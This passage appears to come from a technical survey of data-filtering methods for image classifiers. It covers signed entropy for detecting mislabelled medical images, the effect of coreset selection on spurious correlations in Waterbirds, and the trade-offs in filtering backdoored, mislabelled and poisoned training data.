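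High entropy alone was a poor filter for wrong labels, because difficult images with correct labels had almost the same entropy curves as mislabelled ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues solved this by giving each epoch's entropy a sign, positive if the network's prediction matches the label and negative if it doesn't. A difficult image with a correct label may start with negative values and later gain positive ones, but a mislabelled image usually stays negative.

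They measured detection by the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the wrong labels and flags few correct ones. Adding the sign raised the score from 35 to 48 per cent for skin images with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, and from 52 to 73 per cent for prostate tissue. The method would probably miss backdoored images, because the network soon learns to predict the attacker's label.

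### Rare cases that look difficult

A network may also be uncertain about an example because examples like it are rare. In Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear against water and 95 per cent of the landbirds against land. A network can therefore classify most of the images by their background, but it struggles with a waterbird on land. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to its meaning. A trigger works in much the same way, but is added by an attacker.

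*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five selection scores on ten datasets with spurious features. Two of the scores, EL2N and entropy, tended to be higher for examples that went against the spurious pattern. Choosing the highest-scoring examples therefore favoured those that went against the pattern, while choosing the lowest-scoring ones made the pattern stronger.

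The researchers judged each network by its accuracy on the group it handled worst, such as waterbirds on land. When they kept the 40 per cent of Waterbirds images with the highest EL2N scores, this accuracy was 74.6 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for a random subset. Keeping the images with the lowest scores reduced it to 30.2 per cent. Across the ten datasets, keeping the highest-scoring images did better than random selection on six, equally well on one and worse on three. On a collection of celebrity portraits, worst-group accuracy fell from 58.9 to 38.3 per cent.

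Small subsets of difficult examples performed especially badly. On Waterbirds, choosing the highest-scoring examples helped only when the subset was larger than about 10 per cent of the data, and on some other datasets the threshold was about 40 per cent. This may be partly because the very highest-scoring examples are often mislabelled or highly unusual. When Dharmasiri and colleagues left out the top 3 per cent, worst-group accuracy improved for several of the smallest subsets.

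Balancing the groups did not solve the problem either. On two datasets, the researchers made the number of examples from each group as equal as the data allowed. Worst-group accuracy was still similar or lower when they picked the hardest examples in each group instead of random ones.

A dataset may contain several kinds of bad point at once. Suppose 2,500 of 50,000 images are backdoored and 5,000 others are mislabelled. Keeping the half on which the model is most uncertain could remove all the backdoored images but keep all the mislabelled ones, whose share would double from 10 to 20 per cent. Keeping the most confident half could remove the mislabelled images but double the share of backdoored ones from 5 to 10 per cent. Dropping both the most and the least confident images would lose many rare but genuine ones, and could still miss the targeted poison that EPIC was built to remove, because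 the model's confidence on that poison is not reliably low. No single score suits every kind of bad point, so a defender has to decide in advance which kind to look for.
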